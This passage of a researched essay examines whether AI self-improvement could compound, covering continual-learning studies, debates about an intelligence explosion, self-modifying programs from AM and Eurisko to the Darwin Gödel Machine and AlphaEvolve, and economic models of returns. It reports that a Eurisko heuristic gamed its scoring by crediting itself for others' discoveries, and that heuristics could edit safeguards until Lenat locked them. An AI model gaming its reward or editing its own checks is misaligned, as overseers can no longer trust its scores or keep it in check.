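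Pooling experience would make an AI broader, and at first it would make it improve faster, but its progress would compound only if the better model attracted more users or harder work, which then improved it further. Patel expects some of this, but he also expects diminishing returns, since the first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a great deal, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth might see almost nothing that the others had missed. He notes that earlier supposed feedback loops, such as data from chatbot users, did little to help one company pull ahead of its competitors. Pooled experience therefore seems more likely to produce progress like learner C's than like learner B's, unless the AI also learns how to learn.

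### Continual learning in late 2026

Pooling depends on continual learning, in which a system learns while in use and retains what it learns. The main commercial models have worked differently. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a company may collect feedback from users, but it then trains, tests and releases a new version. The version that people are talking to doesn't change. A chatbot that remembers a user's name has looked it up in stored notes, without any change to its weights.

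Expectations for continual learning in 2026 were high. In the news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in January, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during the year. Much of the excitement concerned Nested Learning, a Google design in which some parts of a network change quickly to take in new information while others change slowly to preserve what it has already learned. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method probably only made the model "forget a little bit less". Google had tested it on models with at most 1.3 billion weights, and had not tested whether they could acquire new skills in real-world settings. In August 2026 Patel was still describing working continual learning as a future development.

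*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, compared eight methods on the same 8-billion-weight model. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology, with 500 training examples for each. The researchers tested it on all three after every stage.

Methods that rewrite the model's instructions instead of changing its weights learned fastest but also forgot fastest. One of them raised the finance score by almost 40%, but had lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Self-distillation, which trains the model on the new task while pulling its answers towards those of its earlier version, was best at keeping old skills. It was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting points.

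Preserving old knowledge can also make it harder to update, though. In another experiment, the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 while leaving unchanged ones alone. Self-distillation was slow to replace outdated facts, a failure the researchers call "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward, handled changed facts best but was sensitive to errors in the reward. The study therefore found no single best method. To choose the right one, a system would have to distinguish between new skills, changed facts and false signals.

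These results come from one fairly small model, so they don't show what the largest models can do. But they agree with the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), which finds that learning from its own current outputs helps a model avoid forgetting. This is probably because such examples are close to what the model would have done anyway, so the updates disturb less of what it knows.

Continual learning already works in some narrow settings. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, during which 25 product configurations came into use. The models had to learn each new configuration and stay accurate on the old ones without keeping all the earlier sensor data. Continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. But predicting when a machine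 will need maintenance is a single well-defined task with a clear outcome, while most jobs involve many tasks without clear outcomes.

Some researchers think models don't need to keep changing their weights. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues that longer working memory, better retrieval of stored notes and more computing power will produce something that looks like continual learning. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting one student try it, writing down what went wrong and handing the notes to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No set of notes would let a new student play well at the first attempt.

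Which of them is right probably depends on the skill. Notes are a poor substitute for practice on an instrument, but they may work quite well for software engineering, where most of what matters is already text. AI research consists largely of code and written results, so the lack of continual learning may hinder self-improvement less than it would other work. But Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* observes that a deployed system can pile up records and still be no better on day 500 than on day one. The system also has to use its notes to change what it does.

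### Whether learning needs the outside world

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that broad superintelligence would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed argues that an AI confined to a data centre would score better and better on tests but only seem to approach superintelligence.

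Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most work there is nothing to practise on. The internet holds a huge amount of finished code, but for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. A model can write well about the card game Dominion but play it badly, because it has learned to produce advice that looks good. Reed says better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because a system that needs a thousandth of the data still needs some.

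Reed also doesn't think AIs can simulate what is missing. They couldn't tell whether they were improving at a task they had never seen done properly. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. And some information doesn't exist until somebody acts. For instance, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them.

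Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds a similar view of simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a mind must keep learning from its own experience. But Sutton is more hopeful about learning and considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

Forethought replies that people who object as Reed does confuse trained networks with learning algorithms. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, can train a network for either game. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was first used for text but also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, yet people use it to do string theory. If automated researchers found an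 algorithm that learned from as little data as people do, it would probably work outside the data centre too.

The researchers could check this as they went along. For example, they could develop a learning algorithm on coding and mathematics, then measure how fast it learned accounting software or a complicated computer game. Once they had a good algorithm, collecting the remaining data wouldn't take long. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would automate most work within a year of the intelligence explosion.

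The examples support part of this. AlphaZero learned only games, where feedback is unusually clear. The transformer shows that a design can carry over to a new field, but it still needed large amounts of data there. Robots remain weak partly because they lack that much data. So an algorithm may carry over to a new field without keeping its sample efficiency. Humans are the best evidence that both can carry over, since people quickly learn jobs in fields that didn't exist when their brains evolved.

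Reed doubts that anyone could find such an algorithm without a diverse set of real problems to test it on. This worry is reasonable for subtle social or commercial skills, which even a wide range of digital tasks may not fully cover. It is much weaker for AI research, because an AI can try out a new training method in a data centre and get a real result. Reed's argument therefore casts doubt mainly on the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that is superhuman at everything, and less on whether the researcher can keep improving itself.

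The two sides also disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both expect AI to need data from actual jobs. Reed has to assume that collecting this data is slow for any learner, because much of the information appears only as events unfold. Forethought has to assume that a few months of recordings contain most of what matters and that firms will share them. It admits that many firms may refuse because their data sets them apart from competitors, but expects them to give in once a rival has adopted AI.

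Forethought accepts that data would slow self-improvement in two ways. First, companies now improve their training data largely by using human experts, and an AI that surpasses those experts will have to produce better examples from scratch. Second, AIs would have trouble using their own inventions. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it. A newly invented method would have no such material to learn from, so a model with poor sample efficiency could fall back below human level at using techniques it had discovered itself.

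Forethought thinks neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because both would slow each later stage by about the same proportion. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each is still faster than the last. This conclusion depends on the slowdown staying constant. If the first advance took its normal time, the second twice as long as planned and the third four times as long, each would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought expects a constant slowdown because every new method starts without a literature. That is plausible, but later methods could also be stranger and harder to learn from few examples.

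### Whether a poor learner could invent a better one

Forethought expects the first AIs that match human researchers to be less sample-efficient than people, and to make up for this with numbers, speed and knowledge. This is an awkward starting point for its plan, because these AIs would then have to discover how to learn efficiently.

Patel finds this very implausible. People have worked on the problem for most of a century, and the automated researchers would be trying to solve it without the basic learning abilities of a child. He compares the plan to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. He also infers that the companies don't expect a solution soon, because they wouldn't need to spend billions teaching models to use spreadsheets and web browsers in advance if the models were about to learn on the job.

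The inference about spending is weak, because a company might pay for both approaches at once, and the lessons earn money in the meantime. The main objection is stronger, but it assumes, perhaps wrongly, that discovering a learning algorithm takes the same ability that the algorithm would provide. Evolution produced the human brain by trying an enormous number of variants, without understanding anything. Automated researchers would do much better than blind trial and error, and could run many experiments in parallel.

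Patel would be right if good research on learning depends on picking up subtle lessons from a few expensive experiments. In that case, adding copies of an AI that all miss the same lessons would help little. Forethought must assume that extra attempts can replace such lessons, and that there is enough computing power to run those attempts. Evolution's success doesn't show that a search by trial and error would be quick.

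Greenblatt's view is closer to Forethought's. He expects AI to automate AI research fully before it matches the best human learners, by using far more practice and computing power than any person could. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person does. Another commenter on his essay, who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that this could happen in 2028 if automated programming speeds up research. On this view, the lack of continual learning is one of the problems that self-improvement would solve, so it doesn't rule self-improvement out.

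By June 2026 Patel himself treated the question as open. He criticised both those who deny that AI can speed up AI research and those who assume that doing so will produce a godlike AI.

### Compute, generation time and research judgement

Self-improvement can also speed up without a better learning rate. More computing power lets a company run more experiments and train larger models, even if sample efficiency stays the same. A shorter generation time (the time each round takes) brings every gain into use sooner. Better research judgement, meaning choosing worthwhile experiments and knowing which results to trust, would get more out of the same computers.

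Computing power could make up for a low learning rate, but a shortage of it could also hold the learning rate back. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and wrote in 2025 that training runs would soon reach 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. If an AI could learn as well as the best people with the same amount of computation, existing computers would be enough to make it vastly superhuman almost at once. If it needed far more computation than a brain does to learn each lesson, it would improve more slowly. An algorithm can therefore learn from very few examples and still need too much computation for wide use.

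Forethought also points out that some improved algorithms show their full value only in larger training runs, so with a fixed supply of computers, progress might be roughly half as fast. It considers this a greater threat to an intelligence explosion than any shortage of data.

The best reason to think the learning rate matters most is that it may also affect a system's judgement about what research to try. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from, but few detailed records of how good researchers make these decisions. Large experiments are expensive, and each teaches only a few lessons. To have a chance of acquiring judgement from so little data, a system would probably need to learn from a handful of trials rather than millions of examples.

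## Programs that keep their own successful changes

Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that change themselves and keep the changes that work. None of them is close to the machine Good imagined, but they show what one round of self-improvement gains in practice. Often, a program stopped improving because it could not change some part of itself.

### AM and Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat introduced AM, a program for discovering mathematics, in 1976. It started with concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme examples of a concept. AM created new concepts by altering old ones, rated how interesting they were, and worked on the most promising. In this way it got from sets to numbers and rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers.

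AM eventually ran out of things to find. It could add concepts but not heuristics, and the rules Lenat had written for sets helped little with the fields it reached later. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown saw this inability to discover powerful new heuristics as AM's apparent limit. AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines within reach, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared", as Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems*.

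The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too, so that rules could work on other rules and on themselves. Lenat called the resulting program Eurisko. Finding new heuristics was much harder than he had expected, and in *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) attributed the difficulty to the programming language, Lisp.

AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made small changes to it. For example, a program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then applying the same test to the rest. Deleting the comparison leaves a program that tests only whether the lists are the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number. Small changes to Lisp code often produce meaningful mathematics because Lisp and mathematics are closely related, but when the code expressed a heuristic, such changes almost always produced useless or harmful rules.

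Much of AM's apparent ability had therefore come from its notation. Lenat designed a new language in which a heuristic consists of dozens of separate entries, such as when it applies, what it does and how useful it has been. Changing one entry now usually produced a rule that at least made sense. So the program got past AM's limit largely because of its designer's work. The explanation based on notation is plausible, but researchers never tested it thoroughly. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies on why it succeeded and failed.

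Eurisko could change its concepts, its heuristics and the kinds of entry a heuristic could have. It could also edit the code that decided what to work on next, but those edits always caused bugs. Eurisko gave each item a "worth" between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with the item's usefulness.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The program designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and tried to work out a general rule from the differences between winner and loser. After a long series of battles, it arrived at 96 slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons, while most opponents brought about 20 large ships. This fleet won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships.

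The second win is a modest example of one improvement helping the next. Eurisko had learned from its first fleets that the best choice was usually close to an extreme but not at it, and this rule helped it quickly design an important ship for 1982. But Lenat reviewed the results every morning, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for winning and the program 40%. Many of the discoveries were also loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit left 100, enough for the ship to fight on as before.

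In mathematics, the program ran for about 500 hours and produced a thousand new concepts, 200 of them interesting. They included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of entry, but no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already found most of what was easy to find. He also observed that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helps. A program that works on its own method of improvement can therefore run fewer trials in the same computing time.

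Eurisko's scoring could also go wrong. One new heuristic reached almost the highest possible worth, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. Whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its worth without improving anything. Heuristics could edit any safeguard written in the ordinary code, so Lenat eventually stopped them from editing a small part of the program.

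### The success-story algorithm

In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber and his colleagues developed the success-story algorithm, a stricter way to decide which changes to keep. Their program picked its instructions at random, with a probability for each. Some instructions altered these probabilities, so the program could change both how it acted and how it would later change itself. It saved the old values so it could undo any change.

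From time to time, the program checks whether its reward per unit of time has risen after each surviving change. Let R(t) be its total reward up to the present time t, and let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the times of three surviving changes, oldest first. The program keeps all three only if

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < (R(t) − R(v₂))/(t − v₂) < (R(t) − R(v₃))/(t − v₃)

If any of these inequalities fails, the program undoes the most recent change and checks again, until the remaining changes pass or none are left.

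Suppose a program changed itself after 40, 70 and 90 hours, when its total reward was 40, 100 and 160 points. At hour 100 the total is 180.

| Measured from | Reward since then | Hours since then | Reward per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 180 | 100 | 1.80 |
| The change at hour 40 | 140 | 60 | 2.33 |
| The change at hour 70 | 80 | 30 | 2.67 |
| The change at hour 90 | 20 | 10 | 2.00 |

The values in the last column should rise from each row to the next, but the bottom value is lower than the one above it. The program therefore undoes the change it made at hour 90 and keeps the other two.

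The program can undo even old changes. If it earns only 15 points in the next 30 hours, its reward since hour 70 is 1.58 per hour, which is less than the 1.72 per hour since hour 40. It then undoes the change from hour 70 as well. This is the right decision if the change did harm that took time to appear, but if the reward fell only because the task became harder, the program has discarded a useful change.

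The method credits a change with everything that follows, including later changes it made possible. The program can therefore keep a change because that change makes it better at improving itself. The method also counts the time the program spends experimenting, so time wasted on bad ideas counts against it.

Passing the test doesn't show that improvement is compounding. The program in the example passes, but each change added the same amount to its rate, which rose from 1 point an hour to 2 and then to 3.

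Schmidhuber's group tried the method on small simulated problems such as mazes. The researchers supplied the instructions, the reward and the test, and the program could not change any of them. The program found its changes largely by chance, and finding improvements this way takes longer once the easy ones are gone.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It would not need to undo changes to itself, because it would make only those it had proved beneficial. The machine starts with a description of its own code and a set of axioms about its hardware, surroundings and goal. It searches for a proof that rewriting part of itself now would bring more expected reward than staying as it is and continuing to search, and it makes the change only if it finds one. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains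 that the machine may even replace the part that searches for proofs, on the same condition.

A Gödel machine must prove that a change is beneficial before making it, so if its axioms are correct, it never makes a change that it should expect to be harmful. But such proofs are almost impossible to find for realistic AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help one language model and confuse another, and no theory of these models is precise enough to prove which will happen. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also shows that some true statements have no proof, so the machine might have to pass over some good changes even with unlimited computing power.

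The success-story algorithm can accept a bad change and correct it later. The Gödel machine avoids the mistake but may never change at all.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave up the proof and returned to testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a simple harness. The model can run commands and can view or overwrite files. Each round then has four steps:

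1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task the agent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The agent writes the improvement into its own code, which creates a new version.
4. The new version attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

A version can join the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, because it may contain an idea that becomes useful later. The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

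1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of an agent that solves 20% of the tasks and has no offspring. The system therefore favours good agents but keeps returning to weaker ones.

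Over 80 rounds, the agents improved their own tools and methods. One agent replaced specific lines in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Others made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured progress on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from software projects, and on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

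| Version of the system | SWE-bench tasks solved | Polyglot tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always picked | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad change could damage every later version, and the system made almost no progress.

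Recursion contributed less, accounting for 11 of the 30 points the full system gained on SWE-bench. A run where the starting agent, which never improved, made all the changes still gained 19 points. When improved agents made the changes, 51% of the new versions could still edit code, compared with about 33% when the starting agent made them. This is some evidence that the system became better at changing itself.

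The two runs had the same number of rounds, but the full run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, while the run with a fixed modifier cost about $10,000. Spending more on the fixed-modifier run might have narrowed the difference in results, although probably not by much, because its gains tapered off early.

The headline scores probably also overstate the gain. The best agent improved by 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but by 16.5 points on the whole benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour agents that were lucky on those particular tasks.

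Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether the improvements still helped when they replaced the language model. They did on SWE-bench, where the starting agent solved 19.0% of tasks with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the improved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, where the search had used OpenAI's o3-mini, the improvements hardly helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 35.6% to 36.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3%. The Polyglot agent may have learned mainly to compensate for o3-mini's weaknesses.

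The system could change only the code around the model. The model, the benchmark, the archive, the rule for picking agents and the instructions for suggesting improvements all stayed the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say such a system could in principle rewrite its own training code, but retraining a model would have cost too much. They leave open whether more rounds would have brought further gains.

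### Successors that change the improving step

An agent that solves many tasks may still be poor at producing better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reviews, therefore rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. Suppose agent A solves 50% of the tasks but its descendants average 45%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 55%. B gets the higher rating. The success-story algorithm similarly rates a change by what it leads to. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of how an agent's descendants will perform would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate their performance from the few descendants it has tested.

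*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) instead changes the evidence used for each modification. It compares how several agents handled the same task, which makes it easier to tell a flaw in an agent's design from an accident on one task. Both systems may search more efficiently, but researchers designed these improvements rather than the programs discovering them.

A few systems let the program change how it improves itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own code while it runs. Another system, Live-SWE-agent, builds new tools for itself during a task.

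The most informative experiments are in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on programming skill being useful both for the benchmark and for modifying an agent. The same wouldn't be true of skill at a task such as writing poetry. A hyperagent therefore has one part that does the task and another that makes modifications, and the second part can rewrite both.

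On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, which is comparable to the earlier system. They did much better outside programming. One task was to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper, and the median score across five runs rose from 0 to 0.71. When the part that makes changes was kept in its original form, the median stayed at 0. The starting score of 0 is misleading because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format, and part of the improvement was learning to do so.

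The hyperagents also invented better ways of improving. Some started to record how each version had performed and keep notes on what had worked. One wrote that version 55 was the most accurate judge of papers but too harsh, that version 64 was more balanced, and that the next version should combine their strengths.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether these methods worked on a new subject. They took hyperagents that had practised on paper review and on designing rewards for simulated robots, and had them build agents to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They kept the modifying part fixed to measure how good it already was.

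| What the new run started with | Median improvement after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Original modifier and original task agent | 0.00 |
| Original modifier and practised task agent | 0.10 |
| Practised modifier and original task agent | 0.62 |
| Practised modifier and practised task agent | 0.63 |

This is good evidence that a program can become better at improving. Almost all the benefit came from the modifying part, and the benefit carried over to a subject the hyperagents had never seen. The formatting problem again exaggerates the difference, because a modifier that finds and fixes it gets a big improvement straight away.

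Another experiment gave weaker evidence for compounding. Hyperagents worked on the grading task for 200 rounds and could keep changing the part of themselves that makes modifications. Those with earlier practice started ahead and reached 0.64, but those without it nearly caught up, reaching 0.61. The difference was not statistically significant.

The practised hyperagents had scored 0.63 after 50 rounds with a fixed modifier, and they reached only 0.64 after 200 rounds in which the modifier could also improve. The grading task may have a low ceiling, which would hide further improvement. A hand-designed grader scored 0.67, and hyperagents that started from it reached only 0.70. On the full benchmark, they raised the grader's accuracy from 56.1% to 60.1%.

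Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. In their main experiments, the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing agents stayed fixed.

### AlphaEvolve

These experiments improved the code around a language model but not the model's training. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that has done a little of both. The system uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to propose changes to a program. It runs each new version, scores it automatically and bases further proposals on the best ones. One of its results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on 49 in 56 years.

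Google also applied AlphaEvolve to a kernel, a small and heavily used program, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel divides a large multiplication into smaller blocks, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better way to choose their size. The score was the kernel's running time on Google's AI chips. The engineers tested the result on matrix shapes that the search had not used, to check that it was general.

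The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average, but according to the *AlphaEvolve* white paper it reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%. The saving was small because the kernel takes up a small part of training. A program that runs 23% faster needs about 19% less time, so if that saves 1% of the total, the kernel must have accounted for about 5%, which is the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

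Repeating the same speed-up would save less each time. A second 23% speed-up of this kernel would save about 0.8% of the original training time, and a third about 0.7%. To keep saving 1%, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding other parts of the training process to improve, and even then it would need 69 such savings to halve the training time.

The feedback is also weak. Faster training makes the next Gemini model cheaper, but no better at finding faster kernels. To improve that ability, Google would have to spend the savings on something else, such as a larger model or more experiments.

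The saving in engineers' time was much greater. The white paper says this kind of work used to take several months and now takes days of automated experiments, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it used to take weeks. If the system can do the same for hundreds of components, the small savings could add up. AlphaEvolve also recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources through better scheduling and made FlashAttention, a widely used part of language models, 32% faster in one configuration.

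Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, but it reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's gain may have been so large because its code had more room for improvement than Google's, which specialists had already tuned.

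AlphaEvolve can improve part of its own method because it also evolves some of the instructions it gives to Gemini. In a test on matrix multiplication, it did worse without this feature. But people still chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs, and the search did not retrain the language models. AlphaEvolve also needs tasks that a computer can score, which excludes much of research.

### Whether the gains grow

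None of these programs has shown gains that grow from round to round. AM stalled, and Eurisko's work on mathematics produced few strong heuristics. The practised hyperagents added almost nothing between 50 and 200 rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points in 80 rounds, but it's hard to tell from one run whether its progress was speeding up or slowing down.

Part of the reason is that the modern experiments began with deliberately simple agents. An agent that can only overwrite whole files has an obvious flaw, and fixing it may bring a larger gain than any later change. The hand-built grader left much less to fix, and the hyperagents improved it only slightly.

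Benchmark scores could also hide compounding. A score cannot exceed 100%, and the last tasks are usually the hardest, so a system's score could rise more slowly even while the system was getting much better at making improvements. A better test would save the modifying part after, say, 0, 20, 40 and 60 rounds, then give each saved version the same starting agent, new task and budget. If later versions produced larger gains, the system would be getting better at making improvements. If the difference in gains between one version and the next also kept growing, that would be strong evidence of compounding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared only an original modifier with a practised one, which can show that improvement happened but not whether it was accelerating.

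These programs don't settle Hall's question about the bootstrap fallacy, because each worked with important parts held fixed. Some of the clearest advances came when people changed one of those parts. Lenat's new language let Eurisko find heuristics that AM could not. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had an agent that solved 50% of SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they switched it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% without another round of self-modification. The gain came from Anthropic's work on the model, which the agent could not change.

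## How much each improvement helps the next

Each improvement to a self-improving AI makes it a better researcher but also uses up an idea, often one of the easier ones. Progress speeds up only if the gain in research ability outweighs the added difficulty of the remaining ideas. No self-modifying program so far has shown accelerating progress for long.

### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this balance the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Like Turing, he illustrated it with a nuclear pile. He chose the one in Chicago where Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial chain reaction in December 1942. A pile's multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If it is below 1, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's pile it was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

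If the factor for AI is below 1, the result is what Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle". Many search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so w units of work might bring a gain of only log(w). An AI that put in a million units would gain about 14, and if it then put in those 14 as well, it would again gain about 14. With returns like these, millions of AIs as brilliant as John von Neumann would achieve little more than one such AI would.

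A factor slightly above 1 would produce an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades without exploding, even though it is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they discover. AIs might join this economy and gradually raise its growth rate.

One argument for a factor well above 1 is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Another is Yudkowsky's older point that a seed AI, unlike human culture, could improve the mind that does the thinking.

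The evidence from evolution suggests that better minds don't always take exponentially more work to produce, which counts against the idea that self-improvement would fizzle out. But natural selection doesn't get better at designing brains when the brains improve, so we can't use it to tell how large an AI's returns would be. Yudkowsky treated the question as open and asked for explicit formulas that evidence could refute. Researchers have since borrowed such a formula from economics.

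### The power-law model

In the usual model, the speed of progress depends on the capability level, A:

speed of progress = k × Aʳ

The constant k sets the overall pace, and r is the returns parameter. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2ʳ.

If r is 0, the speed never changes and A grows in a straight line. If r is between 0 and 1, the speed rises, but by a smaller percentage than A does. If r is 1, the speed rises in proportion to A, so A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, the speed rises by a larger percentage than A does, so A's percentage growth rate keeps increasing. Progress compounds whenever r is above 0, but an explosion in this model requires r to be above 1.

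Doubling times show the effect most clearly. Each doubling requires twice as much improvement as the one before, but the system improves 2ʳ times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2ʳ, or 2^(1 − r), times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Months needed for | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 13.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
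| Fifth doubling | 20.9 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Tenth doubling | 41.8 | 12 | 3.4 |
| All ten doublings | 242 | 120 | 70 |

Ten doublings make the system 1,024 times as capable. They take about 20 years at r = 0.8 and less than six at r = 1.2, although the second doubling takes only about three months longer at r = 0.8.

At r = 1.2, even an infinite number of doublings would take less than 93 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, and shows that infinite growth would require the generation time to shrink towards zero. Something would stop the process first, just as food shortages end the exponential growth of an animal population. The model could still fit over a huge range of capability before then.

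Doubling k halves every number in the table, so the company reaches each point in half the time. Changing r can determine whether progress slows down or speeds up, but changing k can't.

The value of r also depends on how people measure A. Suppose an AI's efficiency doubles every year, and each doubling adds 10 points to its score on some test. Efficiency then grows exponentially, with r = 1, while the score grows linearly, with r = 0, so anyone who claims there will be an explosion has to specify which measure they mean.

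### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The power law doesn't explain where r comes from. For that, most recent models use an equation that the economist Charles I. Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy:

speed of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.52 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A reduces the percentage growth in A that the same researchers achieve to 76% of what it was.

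With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, so it is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find.

Automated researchers change this, because the same computers can run more of them as soon as the software improves. Let C be the computing power that runs the AI researchers, and let A be their efficiency, meaning how much research work they do per unit of computing power. Then L = C × A, and Jones's equation becomes

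speed of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, while the harder ideas multiply it by 0.76. The net effect is a growth rate about 15% higher. If the two exponents change places, r is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. An explosion therefore requires λ to be larger than β.

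The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the intelligence explosion partly because of diminishing returns. As a field matures, each gain takes more research than the last, so he thinks growth is unlikely to keep accelerating. His claim corresponds to a large β in Jones's equation. Data on the American economy seem to support him. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that between 1948 and 2014 US productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15%. Each doubling of effort therefore brought only about 0.27 of a doubling in productivity. If AI research had the same returns, progress would fall far short of an explosion.

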